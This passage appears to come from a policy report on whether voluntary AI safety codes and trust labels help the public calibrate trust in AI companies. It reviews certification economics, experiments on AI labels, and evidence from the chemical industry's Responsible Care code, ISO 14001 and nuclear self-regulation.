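Pollrich and Strausz show that the certifier could earn just as much with exact scores if it charged more for better ones. But US regulators came to distrust such fees after the 2008 financial crisis because they encourage inflated grades. Competition might also help. Lizzeri found that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but his model leaves out some ways they might compete, such as by being lenient.

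A certifier that uses a simple pass mark is not always serving itself, however. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that a pass mark can inform the public better than exact scores do, because a mediocre firm will apply for a pass but not for a published low score. In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs every firm the same. If the cost is 0.4, only firms above 0.8 apply for an exact score, and the public learns only that the rest didn't apply. With a pass mark at 0.5, the whole upper half applies, and the public's average squared error falls by about half. When applying is cheap, exact scores inform the public much better.

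Harbaugh and Rasmusen also looked at environmental labels in rich countries. Of 174 voluntary labels with data on grading, only five gave exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard, and the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Their argument supports pass marks set high enough that many firms fall short, but not an AI code whose minimum all the leading companies already meet.

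### Signing to keep a law away

Companies may sign to avoid a law as well as to win public trust, and a signature given to avoid a law is little evidence that a company is trustworthy. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, consumers bear a cost to organise and demand regulation, so firms can restrain themselves just enough that consumers decide it isn't worth the trouble. The paper also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat of regulation, measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups, was greater.

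On this account a code can be useful even if it is insincere, since companies that cut their toxic releases to head off a law have still cut them. But careful and careless companies both want to head off a law, and the careless may well want to more, since a law would require more of them. If 60% of trustworthy firms and 90% of untrustworthy ones sign, the likelihood ratio is two-thirds. A person who thought a firm 60% likely to be trustworthy should then lower that estimate to 50% on hearing that it has signed. Economists call this adverse selection, and Edelman reported it among websites that carried the TRUSTe privacy seal.

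Whether society gains from such self-restraint depends on what the government would otherwise have done. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* models a regulator and a single firm that can commit in advance to better environmental or social conduct. In the model, the firm's self-regulation makes society better off if the regulator's only tool is a mandatory rule, and worse off if the regulator opts for a voluntary agreement. A one-firm model is only a rough guide to the AI industry, but it is a reason to ask what the White House could credibly have threatened in 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord states that "over time, it may make sense" to write its steps into law.

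### Why empty marks survive

If a mark gives people no information about the firms that carry it, people should learn to ignore it, and firms should then stop applying for it. Edelman considers this objection and gives two reasons why people and firms may not respond this way. Some people learn slowly, judging a mark by the firms that carried it in the past. Others never check and keep trusting a worthless mark indefinitely.

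When the public is slow to revise its opinion of a scheme, careless firms can benefit from the reputation of the firms that joined before them. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* gives the example of a user who has seen a seal on dozens of honest websites. A dubious site can then win that user's business by displaying the same seal. Because a scheme needs good members at the start to earn a reputation, Edelman predicts that the average quality of members will fall over time. One could test this prediction on an AI code that began with a few cautious companies and later admitted many more.

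People who trust a seal without checking it can keep it in use, even if they are a minority. If the seal costs a firm $8,000 a year and each customer it wins over is worth $40, then 200 such customers cover the cost, however many others ignore it.

Both problems are likely to be worse for AI codes than for shopping websites. A shopper whose parcel never arrives learns something about the site's seal. In Spence's market, the employer finds out how productive a worker is after hiring them and adjusts the next wage offer. But members of the public don't usually find out whether an AI company ran the tests it promised. Professional investors may not do much better. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own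 ability to assess the risks as good.

### Sorting firms and changing them

The Bayes test measures whether a signature distinguishes more trustworthy firms from less trustworthy ones, and it treats their conduct as fixed. Defenders of codes can reply that a code may also change how firms behave, as in the earlier example where companies A to D all became ten points more trustworthy. Higher trust in every signer may then be right even when the likelihood ratio is 1.

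Of the open code's 93 signers, 57 were trustworthy from the start and 36 were not. If signing led about 17 of those 36 to reform, 74 of the 93 would be trustworthy, or 80%. The public's estimate, which rose to 80%, would then be correct, whereas without the reforms it was 19 points too high. A survey of public trust would give the same figure in both cases, so only evidence about the signers' conduct can show whether the extra trust is a mistake.

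TRUSTe (2006) made this kind of defence in its reply to Edelman, stating that every site had to change something before it was certified. Some evidence shows change in AI too, but it comes from outside testing, not from signatures. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those fixes made the models safer, but the public could not tell from them which developer was the most careful.

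Sorting and changing are harder to separate than this suggests, because a firm often improves in order to be seen to have improved. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide good quality by informing buyers better, though quality is still lower than if buyers knew everything. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) also links quality to information. Lizzeri's certifier can reveal almost nothing without lowering quality because the firms' quality is fixed, but once firms can choose how much to invest in quality, they need someone to reveal information to give them a reason to invest. A company that improves its testing under a code that all its rivals have signed, and that nobody checks, earns no more trust than a rival that did nothing. Its reason to improve must come from elsewhere, such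 as its own staff or the prospect of a law.

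## How people respond to pledges and labels

If people followed Bayes' rule, they would barely react when a company signed a code that nobody checks, and would react strongly when it passed a demanding audit. Most experiments on AI labels have tested only whether a label raises trust, and it often does. Very few have tested whether a demanding, independently checked label raises trust more than an empty one, and only that comparison bears on calibration. Nearly all of the experiments used certificates for products, so they are weaker evidence about pledges that companies sign.

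### Does a label raise trust?

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults matched to the census by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss seal that requires an outside audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in low-stakes ones.

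The high-stakes rise is about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually call a medium effect, but 0.3 standard deviations of people's first ratings. The study also had no control group. The same people gave ratings before and after a description of the label, so some may have raised their score because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Random assignment avoids part of this problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people were asked to imagine being judged or advised by an invented AI system, such as MyJob, which decides which job applicants get an interview. Some participants saw a certification label and others did not. In the second experiment, a third group saw a longer label that also listed seven guidelines for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group.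 The table gives the difference each label made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Short | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Short | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | (same) | Long | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Long | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

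The labels' effects were in the same direction across the experiments but varied in size. The short label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both used MyJob and recruited mostly young adults through social media. The long label had much smaller effects in the third experiment, whose participants resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, than in the second. Even these smaller effects may be overestimates, because the third experiment's comparison group read that its system "has not received a certification label", a notice that uncertified systems don't ordinarily carry.

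Other studies found little or no effect on trust. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust. In the test most similar to a voluntary code, conducted in Belgium in 2023, Kleizen and colleagues gave citizens general information about ethical AI in government. The information had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). People's existing views about privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better than the information did.

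How researchers describe a label to participants may explain some of the disagreement. De Almeida's team told people that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified the system. Participants had no reason to doubt this strong endorsement, whereas no researcher vouches for a real company's pledge. In *Why so skeptical*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) similarly criticise older research on website seals for often using well-known seals and introducing them favourably.

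### What people say they want

Labels appear more powerful in surveys than in experiments. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. A 2024 survey in Portugal found that transparency and strong regulation were most important for building trust in government AI, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes the experimental evidence on labels as mixed. It also cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certification very important in choosing a financial adviser.

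These answers are weak evidence of what people would do. Saying yes to a label commits people to nothing, and they are probably imagining one that works. Stated and measured reactions can also differ. When Scharowski and colleagues asked where a label would be most welcome, 63% chose the high-stakes case and 22% the low-stakes one. Yet in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label raised trust by about as much for music recommendations as for job applications.

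People may also ask for seals they cannot interpret. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the AI system, but they understood those seals least. Only 55% of the Swiss sample thought the Digital Trust Label addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews by the Swiss team, twelve people said the label failed to show how often the AI was right. Some worried that without such figures a label could lead to "blind trust".

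A government can conclude from surveys like these that a label would be popular, but it would have to observe people choosing between companies to learn whether they would use the label.

### Can people tell a demanding label from an empty one?

In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran conjoint experiments with 203 Germans. They described certificates that differed in several features at once and measured how much each feature affected the AI's perceived trustworthiness. The choice of certifying organisation mattered most. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, while a code of conduct or self-certification had a negligible one.

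If that result holds outside the laboratory, it is awkward for both promoters and critics of voluntary codes, because an unchecked code earns little trust but also fools few people. It may not hold, because a conjoint experiment lists the features for people to compare, while someone who sees a photograph of chief executives at the White House has to find out for themselves who, if anyone, will check that the companies keep their pledges.

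People's responses to a label also seem to depend on whether they already trust the certifier. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, a seal did raise trust among participants who trusted the institution that issued it. That response is reasonable when the institution is strict, but if a respected institution became lax, the people who trusted it most would be the most misled. The Swiss interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify. This is a sensible test, but people can seldom apply it because few labels show who paid for the audit.

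In the second of de Almeida's experiments, the long label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the short label did, even though nobody had told participants that the longer label involved a stricter check. Its list of principles may have helped people understand what the certifier had examined. But any company can print such a list, so people who responded to the list alone would trust careless companies as readily as careful ones.

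Labels with several grades give people a reason to trust some products less. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for low, intermediate or high data security, and their trust rose with the grade. In a follow-up with 100 people in Germany and Austria, Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, used a red, yellow or green light to show how well a product met the seven European guidelines. Trust again rose with the grade, and advertising slogans made no difference. Participants who knew more about AI gave green products higher ratings and red products lower ratings than other participants did.

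In both studies, people rated a product without a label about the same as one with the middle grade. Disclosure theory predicts that the public will treat a missing label as bad news. Pfeuffer's participants did not, but those in de Almeida's third experiment were harsher once someone drew attention to the missing label. Participants who saw a certified system and then an explicitly uncertified one rated the second 0.30 points lower for competence than did those who saw two uncertified systems. A developer that declines to sign an AI code may therefore lose little trust unless journalists or rivals point this out.

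Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and set no criteria for earning them. The experiments therefore show that people can read a graded label, but they don't show that people would ignore a green label that a company had awarded itself. The labels also did not change how people rated the products' brands. This is weak evidence, because the brands were invented and people saw each logo only briefly, but it gives some reason to doubt that a product certificate has much effect on how people see the company that makes the product.

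### Shoppers and website seals

Shoppers don't respond uniformly to the seals that online shops have displayed for decades. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, ran an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certificates made a website seem more trustworthy only if it seemed fairly untrustworthy without them. If a website already seemed trustworthy enough to pass a threshold they call the trust tipping point, a certificate raised neither its perceived trustworthiness nor the number of visitors who registered.

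A seal that works this way narrows the differences in trust between sites. Suppose a seal raises one site's trust score from 40 to 55 and leaves another's at 70. If the first site is a good but unfamiliar shop, the seal has corrected some undertrust. If people were right to be wary of it, the seal has made it harder for them to tell a bad site from a good one. The sites that look worst also stand to gain the most trust from a seal, whether or not they deserve it. AI codes may work the same way, and a company with a poor reputation could gain more from signing than one people already trust.

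Few shoppers seem to check the trust marks they see. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem*, a survey of 1,560 UK adults, included three trust marks that did not exist, and 32% of respondents thought they recognised at least one of them. 72% had never checked whether a mark was genuine or said they would not know how. Amtivo sells certification, so it has an interest in shoppers learning to tell real marks from false ones. Recognising a mark is also not the same as relying on it. Still, people who cannot tell an invented mark from a real one are unlikely to know which real marks have stricter audits.

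Some shoppers have instead become suspicious of seals in general. Lins and colleagues cite a survey in which some consumers trusted a website less when it displayed one. This reaction is reasonable if bad sites buy seals more often than good ones, but otherwise it penalises honest shops that display them.

### Labels on systems of known quality

Researchers can't tell whether a label improves calibration unless they know how good the labelled thing is. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market in which they knew the quality of each AI system. Their 330 participants had to spot skin cancer in images, decide loan applications and detect fake hotel reviews, and earned money for each correct answer. In each of ten rounds per task, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time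 and bad ones about 15%.

One set of participants saw only the systems' names. Another set also saw an accuracy score for each system, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Good systems were thus three times as likely as bad ones to have a high score, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. How much a high score should reassure people still depended on how many bad systems there were:

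| Bad systems in the pool of ten | Systems with a high score | Share of those that are good | Extra earnings per task from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 6 | 67% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 4 | 25% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

A correct answer earned 30 coins, so with three bad systems the scores were worth about 1.2 extra correct answers in ten. With nine bad systems, someone who picked at random among the high scorers would still choose a bad one three times out of four. It made sense to ignore the AI systems altogether in that market, but many people kept using them.

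People who saw the scores delegated to better systems than people who saw only names, but they did not delegate more often. This is the best evidence so far that an imperfect label can improve calibration without raising trust overall.

Accurate information did not remove undertrust, however. Erlei and colleagues told another group exactly which systems were good, and these participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though few could have expected to be right 90% of the time on their own.

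The experiment did not include a label that good and bad systems carried equally often, so it cannot show whether people would have followed an uninformative label too. Participants also learned after every round whether the answer was right, but the public cannot get such feedback on a company's promise to test its models.

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of a study with 644 people, describes how experience with an AI system changes the effect of certification on trust. Participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some systems were certified and some were not, and each group included both reliable and unreliable systems. Before using the system, participants trusted certified systems about 11% more than uncertified ones and reported being about 5% less vigilant with them. Afterward, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system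 had been, and certification no longer had a direct effect.

The certificate also did some good. Among people with an unreliable system, those whose system was certified followed its correct advice more often. But they were also more disappointed in the system, and that disappointment lowered their trust.

### After a broken promise

That disappointment came from failures that people saw for themselves. But they would learn from the news that an AI company had skipped a promised safety test, and they might not know how serious the lapse was or whether other companies had done the same. None of these experiments told people that a particular company had broken its pledge and then measured their trust in its rivals.

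Research on website seals offers a partial guide. In an experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that shoppers became sceptical of a seal when it seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. The sceptical shoppers then inferred that the website was trying to manipulate them and trusted it less. A careful firm can therefore lose trust because people doubt its certifier.

A scandal's effect on calibration depends on whom people blame. If they lower their trust only in the company that broke its promise, their trust becomes better calibrated. If they turn against every signatory, careful companies lose trust because of a careless one's conduct and have less reason to join the next code. If they never hear of the breach, or forget it within a month, the careless company keeps whatever trust it gained by signing.

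### An experiment that would measure calibration

A researcher could measure calibration by varying a company's label and its true record independently. Participants would read about invented AI companies. Half the companies would have kept nine of their ten past safety promises, and the other half only three. Within each half, the researcher would assign labels at random: no label, a signed pledge that nobody checks, a certificate the company awarded itself, or a pass from an independent auditor. For each company, participants would see the label and a few incomplete news reports about its conduct.

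They would then decide how much of a £10 stake to entrust to each company, and companies with good records would return more money. A stake measures trust better than a rating does because people lose money if they choose badly. Since the labels in this first stage are random, they carry no information about a company's record, so any extra money they attract is unearned. The researcher would also measure how much more people entrusted to companies with good records than to those with bad ones, with and without a label. If the difference were smaller with a label, people would be relying on the label instead of the news reports.

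Randomly assigned labels cannot show whether people use an informative label well, so the second stage would tie labels to companies' records. It could reuse the rates from the earlier invented example of an open code and an audited one. Participants would learn who checks companies and what happens to those that fail, but not the rates. They would start from a 60% chance that a company is trustworthy. Well-calibrated people would then put the chance at 61% for a signer of the open code and 86% for a company that passed the audit.

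If participants gave both companies 80%, both labels would have raised trust, and researchers who measured only that rise would count both as successes. But participants would trust the first company too much and the second too little, and they would not know that one label was much better evidence than the other.

Finally, participants would read that one signatory had broken its promise. The researcher would measure their trust in that company, in the code's other signatories, and in companies that signed nothing, then again a month later. Some participants should never learn during the experiment whether their choices were right, because most of the public is in that position.

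## Whether industry codes changed conduct in other sectors

The US chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on whether a voluntary code changes what companies do. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports from manufacturing plants on their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals. Plants must report even if their owners have not signed a code, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years.

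The comparison is still difficult because companies choose whether to join. Suppose members of a code cut their pollution by 5% a year and non-members by 3%. The code may have caused the difference, or the members may have been going to buy cleaner equipment anyway. The comparison can also understate the code's effect, if the companies that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

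In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little by itself to win back trust.

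The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with a code called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, which together contained over 100 management practices. The practices specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

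Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that these codes have emerged only in industries that the public or government considers unsafe or untrustworthy. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, which draws partly on his work with Nash, Lenox (2004) warns that such codes are prone to adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Members may sign a code and then avoid the work it requires (moral hazard), while others may leave their rivals to pay for repairing the industry's shared reputation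 (free riding).

King and Lenox also warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" for the worst firms. Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to tell good firms from bad. A common code makes the firms look more alike, so outsiders have a harder time calibrating their trust.

### Members' pollution

From 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

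Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as were larger firms and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Membership was therefore, if anything, a sign of worse pollution. King and Lenox add that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have told the public that its pollution had dropped since it joined. But non-members were also reducing their pollution, and their annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than in 1987–89, while the members' rate rose by about two points.

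King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, to remove differences between the kinds of firm that did and did not join. That comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The estimate still pointed towards slower improvement by members, but it was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore gives no support to the claim that the code reduced members' pollution, and only weak support to the claim that it made things worse.

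The code might also have changed the conduct of companies that never signed it. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would make the code look useless even though it had helped to clean up the industry.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used a different method on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for what economists call instruments, influences that made a plant's owner more likely to join but had no other effect on pollution at that plant. A firm joins with all its plants, so the circumstances of its other plants can serve as an instrument.

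An earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, and membership also brings its Louisiana plant under the code. The pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change what the Louisiana plant emits. If pollution in Louisiana changes anyway, the code is the likely cause.

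By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of cuts.

The method assumes that what a firm learns by cleaning up one plant doesn't help it clean up another, which is doubtful for a large company with a central environmental department. But in the Dow example, shared learning would make the code look better than it was, so it would not explain a rise in pollution.

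A bigger reason for caution is that the size of the estimated effect changed between versions of the study. The working paper covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate was a small increase, with a range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Members looked about 20% worse than non-members before the correction for who joins, but only 3–5% worse after it, a gap that was not statistically significant. The two versions differ on whether the code did harm, but neither found that it reduced pollution.

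### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a more favourable result when they looked at accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for the kind of firm that joined, the economists estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

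Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a law on hazardous air pollutants as their instrumental variable. Firms that already had to cut these pollutants were more likely to join Responsible Care because joining added little cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the equipment for removing pollutants from exhaust air does nothing to prevent a fall or an explosion. The instrument would still be invalid if plants that emit more of these pollutants also run more dangerous processes, in ways the study's hazard controls do not capture.

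The presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* gives a model's estimates of what happened at member plants and what would have happened there without the code.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents in chemical processes or involving safety rules related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 |
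| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The figures without the code cannot all be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first and should not outnumber them. The data included only 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years, which is probably too few for the model to estimate the size of the reductions reliably. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

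Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with similar plants outside the code and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure, so it could miss a difference in how seriously managers took safety. Both methods point to fewer accidents among members, but the 69% figure deserves little weight.

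According to the presentation, the code reduced accidents but not pollution because improving safety was cheaper and saved companies more money. Managers could prevent some accidents by paying more attention and correcting errors, and fewer accidents meant lower liability and insurance costs. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so releasing less of them did not necessarily save money. The companies had made both promises under the same code, with the same lack of outside checks, and seem to have kept the one that was in their own interest.

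Even the safety benefit may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the code helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### When outside certification became compulsory

Critics had long complained that no independent party checked whether members followed Responsible Care. Li and colleagues describe a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants called. In 1996 the trade association introduced reviews by other companies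 in the industry. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside bodies, which members had to obtain from 2005 and renew every three years. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modernised management system. It also pointed out that the Johannesburg World Summit on Sustainable Development had formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. This recognition came two years after King and Lenox had found no sign that members were cutting pollution faster than non-members.

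If the lack of outside checks had been the main problem, members' pollution should have fallen faster once certification began. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested this on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at plants outside the code, and used instruments to allow for who had joined. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect. (Li and colleagues had earlier cited a 2013 draft as evidence that it did reduce emissions, but the published study does not bear this out.)

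The result was the same for accidents. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

This kind of comparison assumes that members and non-members would have followed the same trend if certification had never begun. It also requires a clear starting date, which Responsible Care did not have. Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming, and some may have improved before 2005, which would make the studies understate the effect. The association also adopted a new security code in 2002 and a new management system in 2003.

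It may matter more that the certifiers examined a company's management practices. A company could pass by having a sound procedure for reducing pollution, regardless of how much its pollution fell.

### ISO 14001

The findings are more encouraging for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A plant that adopts it has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution.

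In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US plants classed as major sources of pollution under clean-air law. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions and legal record. A companion paper by Potoski and Prakash, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined whether certified plants obeyed the law. The average plant was out of compliance with air-pollution rules for 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001. The paper estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years.

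To separate the effect of certification from differences in which plants joined, Potoski and Prakash first modelled which plants sought certification, using their size, inspections and records from 1995 and 1996. They then adjusted the comparison for each plant's likelihood of joining. This required a factor that affected joining but not later compliance. They chose past emissions, on the grounds that US clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures instead of amounts. One could object that heavy polluters have more equipment to maintain, and so more ways to break the rules. Potoski and Prakash report that their result does not depend on this choice, but without it they have to rely on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the unexplained differences. Only 151 of the 3,709 plants in their sample were certified.

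Any plant could apply for certification, however poor its record, so the standard did not work by admitting only good companies. Heavier polluters were more likely to apply, up to a point. Plants that had complied some of the time were also more likely to apply than those that had always or never complied. A buyer would have been wrong to take the certificate as proof of a clean past, but if the estimates are right, it was better evidence of what the plant did next.

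Companies adopted ISO 14001 and Responsible Care for different reasons. A plant's managers chose ISO 14001 for its own sake and paid between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up the system and have an outsider audit it. Responsible Care came with membership in a trade association that also lobbied for chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper estimates that an otherwise average plant had a 40% chance of participating in Responsible Care if its owner had belonged to the association before the code existed, and a 7% chance if it had not. Many participants may have wanted the lobbying and accepted the code along with it.

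ISO 14001 also normally involves outside audits, with another every year to keep the certificate. Potoski and Prakash think this discourages deliberate rule-breaking, while the management system catches breaches that come from ignorance. They offer this as a conjecture, because they cannot tell from their data which part of the standard made the difference. The results of certification under Responsible Care are a reason to doubt that outside audits were enough by themselves. Managers who paid for ISO 14001 may also have already decided to take the environment more seriously, which their records from 1995 and 1996 would not reveal.

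Results for other voluntary programmes are just as mixed. The EPA launched its 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals. Li and colleagues cite some studies that conclude it was effective and others that conclude it was not. They also cite a study of ski resorts that found no evidence that members of the Sustainable Slopes Program performed better.

### Codes with a regulator behind them

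In the nuclear power industry, the possible harm is rarer and much worse. US nuclear operators regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, a scholar of industry self-regulation, who concluded that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Unlike the chemical association, the institute could call on a government regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so operators had less reason to fear that spending more on safety would lose them business.

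Rees based his verdict on a detailed case study and did not compare members with non-members. The study shows how a code with sanctions can work, but it does not establish how much of the improvement came from the code and how much from the commission.

Other research suggests that codes work best alongside enforcement. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with poor records of legal compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate. They conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's own sense of what it ought to do but cannot replace enforcement that deters. This finding gives little reason to expect a code to reform the worst companies in an industry. It also gives the public a reason to put less weight on a signature from a company that has broken rules before.

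In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King later described what effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care had many forums from the start and outside certifiers from 2005, yet researchers found no fall in pollution they could attribute to either.

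Outside pressure seems to matter more. Nuclear operators faced a regulator that could close a plant. The plants in the ISO 14001 studies faced inspections and fines under clean-air law, and chemical companies could lose money through liability and insurance after an accident. The weakest results were for chemical emissions, some of which were legal and cost the company nothing. These few cases also differ in other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

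### From chemical plants to AI developers

The leading AI developers resemble nuclear operators more than chemical companies, both in number and in the kind of harm people fear from them. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did, so they lose more by showing restraint.

AI companies are harder to study than chemical companies because so few of them have stayed outside the codes. Every method used to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, needed public reports from hundreds of firms outside the code as well as from members. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

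The problem is worse when harms are rare. The chemical plants in the accident study had about 1.3 serious accidents per 100 plant-years. If each of six AI companies had the same yearly risk, there would be a 68% chance that none of them had a serious accident in five years. A code that halved the risk would raise that chance to 83%. Five years without a serious accident would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely under that code as under one that did nothing, so the public would learn very little about whether the code worked.

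Researchers could instead count more frequent events, such as promised tests that a company did not run, or measure how many days it took to report an incident. They would have to choose these measures carefully. Chemical companies in the code reported their progress on more than 100 management practices every year, but their pollution fell no faster than that of companies outside it.

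## Whether trust marks and labels identified better firms

To find out whether better firms are more likely to carry a trust mark, a researcher needs a measure of conduct that comes from neither the firms nor the certifier. Such measures are rare, but an economist found one for privacy seals on websites.

### Privacy seals on websites

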